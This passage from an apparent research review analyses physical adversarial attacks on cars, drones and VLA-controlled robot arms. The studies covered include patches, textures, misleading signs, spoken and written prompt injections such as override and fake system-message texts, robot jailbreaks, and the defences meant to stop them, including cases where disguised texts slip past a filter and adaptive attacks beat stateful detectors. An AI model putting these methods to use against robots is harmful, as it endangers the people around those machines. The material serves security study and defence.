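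Wang and colleagues' own measure allows the success rate to change as the car approaches. They divide the distance d over which the car can detect the sign into n equal stretches and calculate

SysHA = Π fᵢ^(d / nvt)

SysAA = 1 − Π (1 − gᵢ)^(d / nvt)

where Π means multiplying over all the stretches. SysHA is the estimated success rate of a hiding attack, and fᵢ is the share of frames in stretch i in which it works. SysAA and gᵢ are the same for a false sign. The car travels at speed v and needs time t to memorise a sign, so d/vt is the number of detection moments, and the exponent divides them equally among the stretches. If a hiding attack never works in one stretch, its overall score is zero.

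The table gives the results for printed stop signs, which the researchers filmed outdoors before running the footage through research models. "Transfer" is the average over six models that the attacker hadn't used.

| Hiding attack | White-box, per frame | White-box, SysHA | Transfer, per frame | Transfer, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
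| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Even attackers with full access to the model did badly by this measure. White-box RP2 hid the sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, and failing at one range of distances is enough to make the whole attack fail. The version of SIB that creates false signs worked in fewer frames than the hiding version, but its SysAA was 87.6% with full access and 64.2% after transfer. These figures are predictions from research models, since the researchers didn't test false signs on the commercial cars.

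The predictions also depend heavily on t, the time a car needs to memorise a sign, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. The tests showed only that one second was enough. At 30 mph, the formula gives white-box SIB a success rate of about 70% if the car needs one second, but about 0.1% if it needs a twentieth of a second. The 45.1% in the table is an average over this range of times and three speeds.

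Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed on real cars. All six versions of the stickers failed against the one car without memory, and the only car that the attacks fooled had it. Wang and colleagues say they don't know why that car was so vulnerable, or why only its stop-sign detection failed.

### Drones that follow a person

A car's sign reader may only change a symbol on the dashboard, but a drone that follows someone turns each image directly into movement. It draws a box around the person and flies forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed umbrellas with patterns that make the box shrink, so the drone flies closer.

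The geometry is simple. An object's apparent size is inversely proportional to its distance. If the pattern shrinks the box to a fraction r of its proper size, a drone that starts at distance d₀ restores the original size when it reaches

d = r × d₀

With r fixed at one half, a drone that starts 12 metres away stops at six. To bring it closer, Xie and colleagues designed patterns with smaller shapes inside larger ones, so that r keeps falling as the drone approaches and more detail becomes visible. They tested these on their own drone with full access to its tracking model. For safety, a person carried the drone forward until the box regained its original size. The drone came within half a metre from all seven starting distances with the nested patterns, but from none of them with the simpler patterns.

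The nested patterns, however, transferred poorly to other research models, scoring 4.0% on average compared with 13.1% for the simpler ones. A simple pattern that looked a little like a standing person scored highest, at 18.2%. The umbrella with this pattern was also the only one that worked on all three commercial drones the researchers bought, which they flew ten times each.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Crashed |
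|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Not applicable | Not applicable | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Not applicable | Not applicable | 80% |

Xie and colleagues suspect that the two smaller drones lack checks that the Mini 4 Pro has. The starting distance probably matters too. By the formula above, shrinking the box to a quarter of its size would bring a drone from two metres away to half a metre, but one that started 12 metres away would still be three metres away.

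The results include no comparison flights with an ordinary umbrella, but in at least one flight the Mini 4 Pro's controller showed the box locking on to a small part of the pattern, which supports the researchers' explanation. The score on research models was too low this time, after being too high for the cars.

### Robot arms

A robot arm's camera may see an object from many sides during a task, and a flat patch looks different from each. *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore colours the surface of the object the robot has to pick up. The simulator can't calculate how a change in colour would affect the model's output, so *Tex3D* draws the object with a second program that can, then pastes it into the simulated scene. The attack gives most weight to decisive moments, such as the grasp, and averages over changes in the object's position, the viewing angle, the lighting and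 the sharpness of the image.

In simulation, π₀ failed 4.6% of its tasks with ordinary objects, 10.7% with randomly coloured noise on them and 71.8% with Tex3D's textures. Textures made using OpenVLA still caused π₀ to fail about 40% of its tasks. They caused π₀.₅ to fail about 32%, compared with 7.4% with noise.

Chen and colleagues then 3D-printed the objects and ran 100 trials per task on a Franka arm. Failure rates were 66.8% to 67.6% with Tex3D's textures, 40.8% to 50.8% with an ordinary patch, and 49.8% to 56.6% with a patch prepared using expectation over transformation, which averages over simulated conditions. The averaging made the patch somewhat more effective, but colouring the object worked better. The comparison gives no failure rate for the arm with unaltered objects, so it isn't clear how many of the failures the attacks caused.

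Wang, Han and colleagues do report this baseline in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026). They tested printed patches on a ROKAE arm running OpenVLA, with 50 trials per condition. The success rate fell from 72% to 12% in one comparison and from 58% to 8% in another, so the patches caused the arm to fail at roughly 85% of the tasks it would otherwise have completed.

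The attacker in this study has inside information about the model but sees only the start of a task, normally the first 40 images, or roughly seven seconds at OpenVLA's usual speed. The patch then has to work for the rest of the task. Nobody could design and print a patch in the middle of a task, so a real attacker would have to prepare it from one run of the task and hope that the next run began in much the same way.

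Results for a newer attack, OAPA, differ from earlier findings on transfer between unrelated models. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) used FastWAM to make a patch. FastWAM is a "world action model", which both chooses actions and predicts how the scene will change. They placed the patch, a simulated square 25 cm wide, under an object the robot had to move. The table shows failure rates across 400 simulated rollouts for four models that the attacker hadn't used.

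| Victim | No patch | Random patch | UPA-RFAS | OAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaWAM | 1.0% | 7.8% | 19.0% | 58.3% |
| Cosmos Policy | 1.5% | 14.0% | 25.5% | 58.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 3.8% | 12.5% | 33.8% | 50.8% |
| π₀ | 7.0% | 23.8% | 51.0% | 75.8% |

By the calculation used earlier for DURA, OAPA made π₀ fail about 68% of the tasks it would have completed with a random patch in view. Older patches made on OpenVLA had hardly affected π₀. The patch's position explains part of the difference. When Liu and colleagues moved the same patch to other places on the table, π₀'s failure rate dropped to between 23% and 50%. Printed versions also disrupted a real robot, but the main paper gives no success rates or trial counts for those tests.

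Two attacks from earlier sections have even less evidence from physical robots. Lu and colleagues tested UPA-RFAS on three tasks, three times each, and the robot failed every time. Han and colleagues demonstrated DURA on one task and didn't report how often it succeeded.

### How attackers use trials on the physical target

Nearly all of these physical trials tested a finished pattern. The table lists the studies that give at least a rough count.

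| Target | Where the attacker prepared the pattern | Physical trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One car (2019) | Own classifiers and a television | Several laps | About 40% of printed signs worked |
| Four car models | Two public detectors | 3 passes per combination, 90 in total | 2 of 30 combinations worked |
| Three commercial drones | Research tracking models | 10 flights per drone | Two drones crashed in 60% and 80% of flights |
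| Franka arm (Tex3D) | Simulator | 100 per task | 66.8% to 67.6% of trials failed |
| ROKAE arm | The robot's own model | 50 per condition | Success fell by 50 to 60 percentage points |
| Robot arm (UPA-RFAS) | A different model | 3 per task | Every trial failed |

None of these studies describes using results from the physical target to redesign a pattern. The drone researchers came closest when they tried several umbrellas, found that only one worked, and learned that crouching to hide the whole body behind the umbrella made the attack more effective. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attacker who reacts to the target during the attack. A car drives ahead of a self-driving car, displays patches prepared in advance, and switches between them to lead the victim along a chosen route. The tests used a driving simulator and a DonkeyCar, a small model car, rather than a commercial vehicle.

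Choosing among finished patterns takes far fewer trials than designing one by querying the target. In Wang and colleagues' traffic-sign study, testing 14 signs three times each took more than two hours per car, or about three minutes per pass. At that pace, DURA's smallest tested budget of 12,800 queries would take about 600 hours of driving. Testing all six versions of a hiding attack on one kind of sign, three times each, would take about an hour.

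That hour would be very useful to an attacker. Someone who picked one of the 30 combinations at random would have a 6.67% chance of success. But for one of the five pairs of car and sign, someone who rented the victim's model of car and tested all six versions would have found two that hid the stop sign every time. For the other four pairs, they would have learned that no version was likely to work, and could have avoided a wasted attempt. So for an attacker with a private copy, the share of pairs that were vulnerable, one in five, is more relevant than the 6.67% success rate.

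### How far the car results apply to robots run by VLA models

The 6.67% figure is not a reliable estimate for robot arms. The attackers in that study had no access to the cars' secret models, but a robot may run a VLA model that anyone can download. The arms in the best-documented physical tests were also much easier to disrupt than the cars, although the attackers in those tests usually knew more about the model.

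The sign-memory result carries over even less directly. A car can store a stop sign because the sign stays in place and has a fixed meaning. OpenVLA uses only the current image and doesn't store what it saw earlier, so recognizing the bread correctly in one image doesn't protect it from a patch in the next. Some newer models process several images at once, but that doesn't mean they remember an object until the task is over.

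The contrast between needing one success and needing many applies to robots in a different form. An attacker who wants an arm to fail may need to disturb only the grasp, which is closer to the false-sign case, although the arm might recover and try again. Making the arm complete a different task requires keeping control through a long series of movements, which is closer to hiding a sign. This fits the earlier finding that patches designed to steer a robot succeed less often than patches designed only to disrupt it.

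The drones are a better comparison than the cars in that images continuously control their movement. But a drone's tracker follows one object and a separate controller controls the flight, while a VLA model does both. The arm tests used VLA models, but on researchers' own equipment. A commercial robot may have safety checks that those arms lacked, and the car study shows how much the rest of a product can affect an attack.

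## Attacks through words and signs, which need few queries

A patch takes many queries to develop because nobody can tell by looking at it how it will affect a model. A written instruction is easier to judge. An attacker can write one, test it on a public language model, and then use it once on the robot. This helps most when each physical trial is slow and risky, as in the earlier cost formula.

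A sign that tells a drone where to land relies on what its words mean. Other attacks through words change a few letters of an instruction, so that a person still reads the original command but the robot does something else. These are more like adversarial patches, and attackers usually find them by trying many versions.

### Jailbreaks and misleading signs

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. In 2024, Robey and colleagues introduced RoboPAIR, which automates jailbreaks of robots. One language model writes a request, the robot's model answers, and the first model uses the answer to improve the request. RoboPAIR builds on PAIR, a chatbot attack that its developers said needed only twenty queries. These queries are exchanges of text, so the robot doesn't have to move.

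The RoboPAIR researchers had full access to a self-driving model, partial access to a wheeled robot, and only query access to a robot dog. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) reports RoboPAIR's success rate as 100%, based on samples of five. Because the rate was 100% at every level of access, we can learn little from it about how much access mattered.

An attacker may not need to talk to a robot that reads signs. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed signs to mislead vision-language models that make decisions for drones and cars. Their attacker knows the victim's task and standing instructions and can query the same model the victim uses, but can't see its weights. A second language model generates short phrases, software pastes them onto photographs, and the target model's answers guide the choice of the next phrase. The attacker then searches for the best combination of phrase and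 colours.

The table shows how often the target model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The first three rows use images that were not used to design the signs. The last two use printed signs and photographs taken by a small robotic vehicle's camera while another robot blocked its path.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone choosing a roof to land on | 0.0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
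| Drone looking for a police car | 0.0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Car choosing its next action | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robotic vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic vehicle, sign beside the path | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The effect on GPT-4o is large. Its written explanations mentioned a possible collision but still cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to go on. The effect on InternVL is smaller than it looks, because the model was often wrong even without the sign. By the calculation used earlier for DURA, the sign changed only about 27% of the driving decisions that InternVL would otherwise have got right.

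Burbano and colleagues don't say how many photographs they took of the robotic vehicle's path, and they compared their signs with having no sign, not with a harmless sign. The mere presence of a sign seems unlikely to explain a jump from 4% to 88%, but it might explain part of InternVL's smaller rise. They also ran the landing task in a flight simulator, where the drone's view changed as it moved. The drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, and chose the unsafe one in 92% of runs with a sign.

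The words mattered more than the colours, but the colours sometimes mattered a great deal. In the landing task, poorly chosen words in optimised colours fooled GPT-4o 6% of the time, phrases from the search in plain colours 26%, and the full method 73%. In the police-car task, the figures were 0%, 87% and 92%. The plain-colour tests used every phrase the search had found, not just the best one, so these figures probably exaggerate the benefit of choosing colours. Even so, an attacker who wrote a sensible message without running any queries could succeed much less often than the full method did.

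### Text on objects and speech nearby

Dorzhiev tested a simulated wheeled robot that reads the text on objects and passes it to a language model that sets its destination. The attacker wants to send the robot to a different zone from the one in the original command. Three hand-written texts each combine the original command with an attempt to override it. One contains an instruction to disregard earlier instructions, one imitates a system message, and one imitates the formatting that marks instructions in a chat. The table shows how often each text worked in 100 runs.

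| Model | Direct override | Imitation system message | Imitation formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99% | 93% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3n (about 4B) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Larger models were not consistently safer. But the 100 runs all repeat the same text with the model's random sampling turned off, so they measure how consistently a model responds to one text rather than how often texts of that type succeed.

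The repetition did help with DeepSeek. Dorzhiev found that the model followed the imitation formatting in all of the first five runs but only 61 of 100. With a true rate of 61%, five successes in a row would happen about 8% of the time. Another 15 runs timed out and counted as failures, so the rate among completed runs was about 72%.

The attack is also easier because the robot takes its legitimate commands from text on objects. Anyone who can replace a label could write a different destination. The experiment therefore measures which of two conflicting instructions a model follows. It doesn't show that a robot with a trusted source of commands would obey a stray label.

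Spoken versions of the three texts worked in 89 of 90 runs on DeepSeek. Dorzhiev generated each recording with a computer voice, transcribed it once, and used the same transcript every time. The transcript of the third text had a word error rate of about 92%, but the model still followed it in 29 of 30 runs. A text that relies on meaning can evidently still work after errors that would ruin a finely tuned pattern.

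Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, reports that a team called BT6 made a physical Unitree Go2 robot dog behave aggressively in a demonstration at the Black Hat USA 2026 security conference, without hacking its controller or changing its software. The dog ran on Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0, and the attack reached it only through its camera and microphone. Phrases spoken nearby could make it choose more aggressive behaviour, and a QR code could direct it to run at a person.

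Antipov reports that the team compared the dog's behaviour before, during and after the attack, but gives no success rate or number of trials. The demonstration is good evidence that the attack can work on a real robot with recent models, but not that it works reliably. The team also described the robot ignoring or delaying later commands, which could make it harder for an operator to step in.

### Small changes to an instruction

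SABER, the instruction-editing attack mentioned earlier, is a small language model that Wu and colleagues trained on simulated rollouts with one VLA model, π₀.₅. They tested it on that model and five others, using tasks left out of SABER's training. Average task success fell from 93.9% to 73.3%, a drop of 20.6 percentage points, or about 22% of the original rate.

Most of the drop came from one of LIBERO's four suites. Success fell by 48.9 points on the Goal suite, compared with 8.9 points on Spatial, 8.9 on Object and 15.5 on Long. The Goal tasks all use the same scene, so the robot depends on the instruction to identify the task. Because SABER can replace or remove whole words, the robot may have correctly followed an instruction with a changed meaning in some of the cases counted as failures.

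The edits averaged 13 characters when the aim was to make the task fail, 122 when it was to make the robot take longer, and 64 when it was to cause more collisions and other violations. Many LIBERO instructions are a few dozen characters long, so the longer edits aren't subtle. Wu and colleagues didn't test harmless rewordings, which would have shown how much of the damage comes from unfamiliar wording alone.

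Puthumanaillam and colleagues set a stricter test. Their altered instruction could differ from the original by at most 12 characters and couldn't mention the attacker's goal. Automatic checks, including one by a language model, had to confirm that it still expressed the original command. The attack then had to make the robot complete a different task, such as putting a bowl in the wrong place.

In simulation, the attack succeeded on 82.8% to 97.5% of eligible tasks, depending on which of nine VLA models controlled the robot. Tasks were eligible only if the robot could do both the original task and the attacker's task when asked plainly. The median change was between 2.4 and 5.4 characters.

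The researchers traced the attack's effect in π₀.₅ to the misspelled name of the destination, which the model splits into unfamiliar pieces. When they restored the model's internal representation of that word to its normal state, the movement towards the attacker's target disappeared. Doing the same for other words in the instruction had little effect. The altered letters therefore act much like the altered pixels of an adversarial image. They exploit a difference between what a person reads and what the model processes, rather than persuading the model of anything.

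### Queries for preparation and queries on the victim

Finding these misspellings takes a lot of work. Puthumanaillam and colleagues search for up to eight rounds. In each round, they generate 512 candidate instructions, discard those that break the rules, score the rest on stored observations, and run at most 16 as full rollouts. That makes up to 128 candidate rollouts for each target, plus a few to check that the tasks are possible and to shorten the final edit. Zhou and colleagues' self-testing station runs 500 rollouts a day, so 128 would take about six hours.

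The number of model outputs can be far higher. If each attempt takes 180 actions, as in the earlier example, the two OpenVLA runs that start the search produce 360 observations. Scoring all 512 candidates on every observation would take 184,320 outputs in the first round alone, close to the 204,800 queries in DURA's whole search. The rules reduce this number by removing some candidates, but an attack through words can still need a great many digital queries even when it needs few physical ones.

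The researchers repeated the search on a real SO-100 arm, with fewer rollouts. Unlike in the patch studies described earlier, they used results from the physical robot to improve the attack. They had direct access to the model, and a person reset the objects and stood ready to stop the arm. The arm was therefore both the attacker's private copy and the target. In the final tests, three fine-tuned models did the original tasks reliably with normal instructions, but their success rates fell sharply with altered ones.

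Learning from rollouts can also improve pixel-level attacks. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) uses this method to create altered images that redirect robots, and tests them on six VLA models in simulation.

SABER also learned from rollouts, but an attacker may be able to get most of the same reduction in task success from an ordinary language model without any. Wu and colleagues gave the same editing tools to GPT-5 mini, which had not been trained on rollouts. It reduced task success by 14.5 points, compared with 16.7 for SABER, though it made about twice as many edits across all three aims.

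| Study | Queries for preparation | Trials on physical hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Burbano and colleagues | Photographs shown to the victim's model | Photographs from a robotic vehicle, number not stated |
| Dorzhiev | None described for the three main texts | None |
| Wu and colleagues | Simulated rollouts on π₀.₅ | None |
| Puthumanaillam and colleagues | Stored observations and rollouts, including some on the real arm | 15 per task and instruction |
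| BT6, as Antipov reports | Not reported | Not reported |

None of these studies tests the full sequence that makes words attractive to an attacker, which is preparing the attack on a public model and then trying it once on an unfamiliar robot. The sign tests come closest, but their attacker prepared each sign on the same model that the robot used.

### Whether words transfer better than patches

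Attacks through words and signs should transfer between models. Language models from different companies learn the same languages, so a clear instruction should affect them all in much the same way. An adversarial patch relies on details of a model's weights, which another model may not share.

Dorzhiev provides the most direct support. The three texts were not tuned to a particular model, but 13 of the 15 combinations of text and model worked in most runs. By contrast, Lu and colleagues' patches made a close relative of their surrogate fail up to 94.3% of its tasks, but made π₀ fail at most 16.5%. However, the two tests differ greatly, because the language models only had to choose between destinations, while the VLA models had to produce a long series of movements.

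SABER allows a closer comparison because it attacked VLA models. It reduced success by 16.7 points on π₀.₅, the model it was trained on, and by an average of 21.3 points on the other five. The attack was therefore no less effective on new models, on average, although each model's figure comes from only 60 episodes. This result would be unsurprising if the models simply perform badly on unusual wording, and SABER's training would then have little to do with it.

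How well an attack transfers is also different from how much damage it does. VLA-Hijack's patches, made on OpenVLA, caused the unrelated UniVLA to fail 73.5% of its tasks, compared with 6.9% for random noise. This effect was much larger than SABER's on any model.

In the sign study, Burbano and colleagues use "transferability" to mean that a sign works on new images, not on new models, and they designed separate signs for GPT-4o and InternVL. Their results show that designing a sign for varied views helps it work on new images. A sign designed for a single landing photograph fooled GPT-4o 84% of the time on that photograph but only 48% on new ones. A sign designed for many photographs scored 73% on those photographs and 71% on new ones.

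They also tried an ordinary adversarial patch on the landing task, with full access to the model. It worked 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the image, and 40% of the time when it covered 64%. The signs did much better, but the difference could come from the model, because the patch targeted a third one, LLaVA, which they didn't use in the main sign tests. It could also come from a weak method of making patches.

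Misspelled instructions may transfer between models less well than meaningful ones, because models that split words into different pieces would probably respond differently to the same typo. Puthumanaillam and colleagues searched separately for each model in their main results, so those results don't test transfer. None of these studies prepares word attacks and patches on one model and then tries both on the same unfamiliar robots, with the same definition of success, as a fair comparison would require.

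### What limits these attacks

The attacker needs an input that the robot acts on. A car whose perception module only labels objects won't follow a handwritten order. To alter a typed instruction, the attacker has to intercept it between the operator and the robot, perhaps by tampering with an app. Someone with that access could usually just type the task they want, so the main advantage of a small edit is that it looks like an innocent typo if someone checks the log. Dorzhiev similarly concedes that, in a separate attack that feeds the robot false distance readings, an attacker with the necessary network access could send movement commands directly.

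People can also read signs, so an odd notice beside a robot may reveal the attack even if the robot ignores it, whereas a failed patch may pass for decoration. Attackers have some ways around this. Burbano and colleagues found that signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English could also mislead GPT-4o, and they point out that an attacker could show a message on a display and then delete it. An attacker could also put the message in a QR code, which people can't read by eye.

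Cleaning up the text before it reaches the robot works well against small edits. Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested several methods with π₀.₅ on LIBERO's Goal tasks:

| Treatment of the instruction | Attack success | Normal performance kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 100.0% |
| Standardise spaces | 83.7% | 99.4% |
| Remove punctuation | 58.3% | 98.6% |
| Correct spelling | 31.8% | 96.9% |
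| Replace with the closest known command | 7.4% | 94.2% |

The last result follows partly from the attack's own rules, which allowed an altered instruction only if its closest match among the robot's known commands was the original one. Replacing the altered instruction with its closest match was therefore bound to work well. This defence also limits the robot to a fixed list of commands, so it loses much of the flexibility that makes VLA models useful.

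Filters for meaningful text are harder to judge. Dorzhiev built one that combines fixed rules with a language model that checks suspicious messages. It blocked all the original attack texts, but 2 of 19 disguised versions got through and redirected the robot in nearly every trial. Neither reached the language model, because the rules had already passed them as clean. The filter wrongly blocked none of 20 ordinary commands, but each named only one zone. One rule blocks any message that names both zones, so it would also stop a legitimate request to carry something between them.

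Later models may learn to refuse such instructions, but a model that reads text better can also be easier to mislead. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability on new images to its better text recognition. They also argue that robots can't ignore all signs or obey only approved people. A list of approved people might work in a home, but a self-driving car has to respond to a road worker it has never encountered.

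Another option is to check the robot's plan before it moves. *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* (Patel, 2026) describes PROTEA, which is designed to do this for robots with triggers hidden in their models. Such a check could catch a plan to run at a person, but it would be unlikely to catch a trip to the wrong zone or a bowl placed on the wrong surface, because both are ordinary tasks. It also wouldn't work on models such as OpenVLA, which don't produce a plan to inspect.

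## Whether defenders can detect an attacker's queries

A company that runs an image classifier on its own servers receives every query, so it can look for sequences that resemble someone building an attack. This works well against many known attacks on web services. It works poorly for robots, because their cameras produce long runs of similar images in normal use, much as an attack does. Robots show other warning signs, such as repeated failures, but the detectors for these signs were built to catch accidents and have not been tested against deliberate probing.

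### How stateful detection works

Chen, Carlini and Wagner introduced a method for detecting attacks by comparing each user's queries in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). A small neural network turns each new image into 256 numbers. They trained it to give similar numbers to an image and a slightly rotated, shifted or brightened copy, and different numbers to unrelated images. The detector stores the numbers under the user's account, finds the 50 stored images closest to the new one, and averages their distances from it. If the average falls below a threshold, the detector reports an attack and the company bans the account. The company can delay the ban by a random number of queries so the attacker can't tell which query triggered it.

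The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the training images if they arrived in random order. They then ran two attacks that use only the model's labels. The Boundary Attack took 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections, while a version of Ilyas and colleagues' attack took 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377. Both attacks triggered about one detection every 51 queries, which is close to the maximum for a detector that needs 50 earlier images for comparison. The attacks still succeeded every time, so the protection comes from the cost of opening hundreds or thousands of new accounts.

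*Blacklight* compares each new image with earlier ones from all users, so spreading an attack over many accounts doesn't hide it. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, cuts the image into short overlapping strips, and turns each strip into a code that is hard to reverse. It keeps 50 of these codes as the image's fingerprint. If more than 25 of them match the fingerprint of any earlier image, Blacklight rejects the query.

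In tests with five attacks on four sets of images, the detector Blacklight raised its first alarm after an average of 2 to 48 queries. It caught at least 95% of the queries in every attack except the Boundary Attack, where it caught 62% to 95%. Attackers who kept sending queries after rejections never succeeded within 100,000 queries. Against Chen and colleagues' detector, 78% to 100% of such attackers succeeded, because it caught less than 2% of their queries.

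Attacks that use few queries are harder to detect. Blacklight's developers removed queries from their recorded attacks to imitate future attacks that might need only ten. The detection rate then ranged from 31% to 100%, depending on the attack.

*AdvQDet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) responds to a suspicious query by returning the answer it gave to a similar earlier image, so the attacker learns nothing new. It detected more than 99% of attacks within five queries.

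A detector that catches most known attacks may still miss attacks adapted to it. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reports that adapting attacks to the defence raised their success rate against four stateful detectors from near 0% to almost 100%.

### The trade-off between detection and false alarms

A detector catches more attack queries if it accepts looser matches, but it then flags more innocent images too. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved a limit on how well any detector of this kind can do:

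detection rate ≤ P[‖δ‖ ≤ (K₁ / K₂) × M / (1 − α)]

δ is the random change an attacker makes to an image, ‖δ‖ is its size, and P means probability. M is the average distance between two ordinary images, and α is the chance that the detector wrongly matches two such images. K₁ and K₂ are the largest and smallest factors by which the detector's features can stretch the distance between two images.

A lower false-alarm rate α lowers the limit on detection. A smaller M also lowers it, so detection is harder when ordinary images resemble one another.

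The limit is too loose to predict a real detector's error rates. Cutting α from 5% to 0.1% changes the right-hand side of the inequality inside the brackets by only about 5%. But Hooda and colleagues also measured the trade-off directly in Blacklight and another detector, PIHA, using up to a million images, and found it in both. Attackers also face a trade-off, because larger changes are harder to detect but give a poorer estimate of the gradient.

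The α in the formula applies to a single pair of images. A detector that stores many past images compares each new image with thousands of others, and every comparison is another chance of a false match.

### A test for patterns over time

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) proposed a way to tell attacks from innocent sequences of similar images. The detector groups similar images, much as Blacklight does. Once a group contains 15 images, it checks how the classifier's confidence in one label changes across the group. An attacker chooses each query using the answers to earlier ones, so the confidence tends to drift. The researchers expect it to vary without any pattern when the images are innocent.

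They check for a pattern with the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test:

Q = n(n + 2) × Σ rₖ² / (n − k)

where n is the number of images in the group, rₖ is the correlation between each confidence value and the one k images earlier, and the sum covers several values of k. A large Q means that earlier values help to predict later ones. The detector reports an attack if chance alone would produce such a large Q less than 2.5% of the time.

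The researchers compared their detector with Blacklight on four kinds of sequence, using 100 sequences of each kind and 50 images per sequence. The table shows how many sequences each detector flagged, first for a classifier of 32-pixel images and then for one of 224-pixel images. "Tuned" means they adjusted Blacklight's settings to maximise its overall accuracy.

| Type of sequence | Blacklight | Blacklight, tuned | Lee and colleagues |
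|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 / 100 | 53 / 41 | 100 / 100 |
| Unrelated photographs | 0 / 18 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| One photograph with random noise added | 97 / 76 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Ordinary camera stills | 100 / 96 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

With its usual settings, Blacklight flagged nearly every sequence of camera stills because the stills resemble one another. Tuning removed these false alarms, but Blacklight then missed about half the attacks. The new detector made no mistakes, but with zero false alarms in 100 camera sequences, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

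In a second test, Lee and colleagues hid attack queries among 7,000 innocent images, including 2,000 camera stills. They report an average detection rate of 100%, with average false-positive rates of 0% for the small images and 6% for the larger ones. The detector needed about 20 queries to identify an attack on the small images and about 45 on the larger ones.

The 6% false-positive rate in this test is the share of flagged queries that are innocent, whereas the usual rate is the share of innocent queries that are flagged. If a detector flags 50 attack queries and three of the 7,000 innocent images, the paper's rate is about 6% and the usual rate is about 0.04%. The 6% therefore can't be compared with the 0.1% that Chen and colleagues used. The paper's definition of the detection rate also seems to contain a mistake, because taken literally it would make the two rates add up to 100%. The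 table's comparison of whole sequences uses the usual definitions and is easier to interpret.

An adaptive attack that had beaten earlier detectors never got past the new detector's first stage within 50,000 queries. This is limited evidence for the new detector, because the same attack succeeded at most 55% of the time against Blacklight in these tests. The version tested may have been less effective than the original.

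### Why a robot's camera is harder to monitor

A robot arm that pauses over a table sends its model almost the same image again and again, so M in Hooda and colleagues' formula is very small. Two ordinary frames taken a fifth of a second apart may differ less than two of an attacker's queries do.

The Ljung–Box test probably wouldn't solve this problem. It works if the outputs for innocent images are unrelated over time, which may be true of a classifier that processes camera stills. But a robot's outputs are related because the arm moves smoothly, so a test for patterns over time would find them even during ordinary work.

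Even a low false-alarm rate produces many alarms when the images come from a robot's camera. At five frames a second, a robot that works for eight hours takes in 144,000 images. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 144 alarms a day, or one every 3 minutes and 20 seconds. To average one a day, the rate would have to be about 0.0007%. Consecutive frames are alike, so the alarms might come in bursts, which would leave fewer separate incidents to investigate. But the 0.1% comes from tests on unrelated photographs, and the rate for a robot's camera would probably be much higher.

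The usual responses to a detected query don't suit robots either. Banning accounts doesn't stop someone who attacks by holding up a sign. A robot that rejects a frame still has to do something with its arm, such as stop it or keep moving it without new information. If the robot reused an old answer, as AdvQDet does, it would make a movement chosen for an earlier moment, perhaps one before the gripper had closed around the bread.

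A detector on a robot would also need to remember images for weeks, because someone probing the robot in person might make only a few trials a day. The Blacklight paper suggests clearing the stored fingerprints every day or two. In its tests, a web attacker who paused after each rejection and waited for a daily reset would have needed about three years. The obstacle to a longer memory is that it brings more false matches. Storage is not a problem, since a million fingerprints, enough for roughly a week of the robot's camera images, take up about 2 GB.

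Stateful detection fits better when the robot's model runs on a server that outsiders can reach, which is possible with OpenVLA. An attack like DURA pastes thousands of candidate patches into the same stored frames. Outside the patch, these images would match exactly, whereas two real camera pictures of a still scene differ slightly because of noise. The operator could look for exact repetition, or for images that don't agree with the joint positions the robot reports. Both ideas still need testing, and an attacker who knew about the repetition check could add noise to the images.

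### Failure detectors for robots

Robots often fail without any attack, which gives developers a separate reason to monitor them. *SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector that uses a VLA model's internal features from just before the model produces an action. *SAFE* reports that these features look similar when the robot is failing, even at different tasks. The detector uses a small network, trained on successful and failed rollouts, to turn the features into a failure score.

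SAFE's developers measured how often the detector gave a failed rollout a higher score than a successful one. Guessing would give 50%. On simulated tasks left out of the training, the better of two versions averaged 78%, and it scored 73% with OpenVLA. They also recorded 60 rollouts of each of 13 tasks on a real Franka arm. In the examples they show, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. A detector that notices a frozen arm might also react to a patch like DURA's. In simulation, SAFE could raise the alarm early in a rollout, perhaps sometimes before the point at which a person judged that the task had failed.

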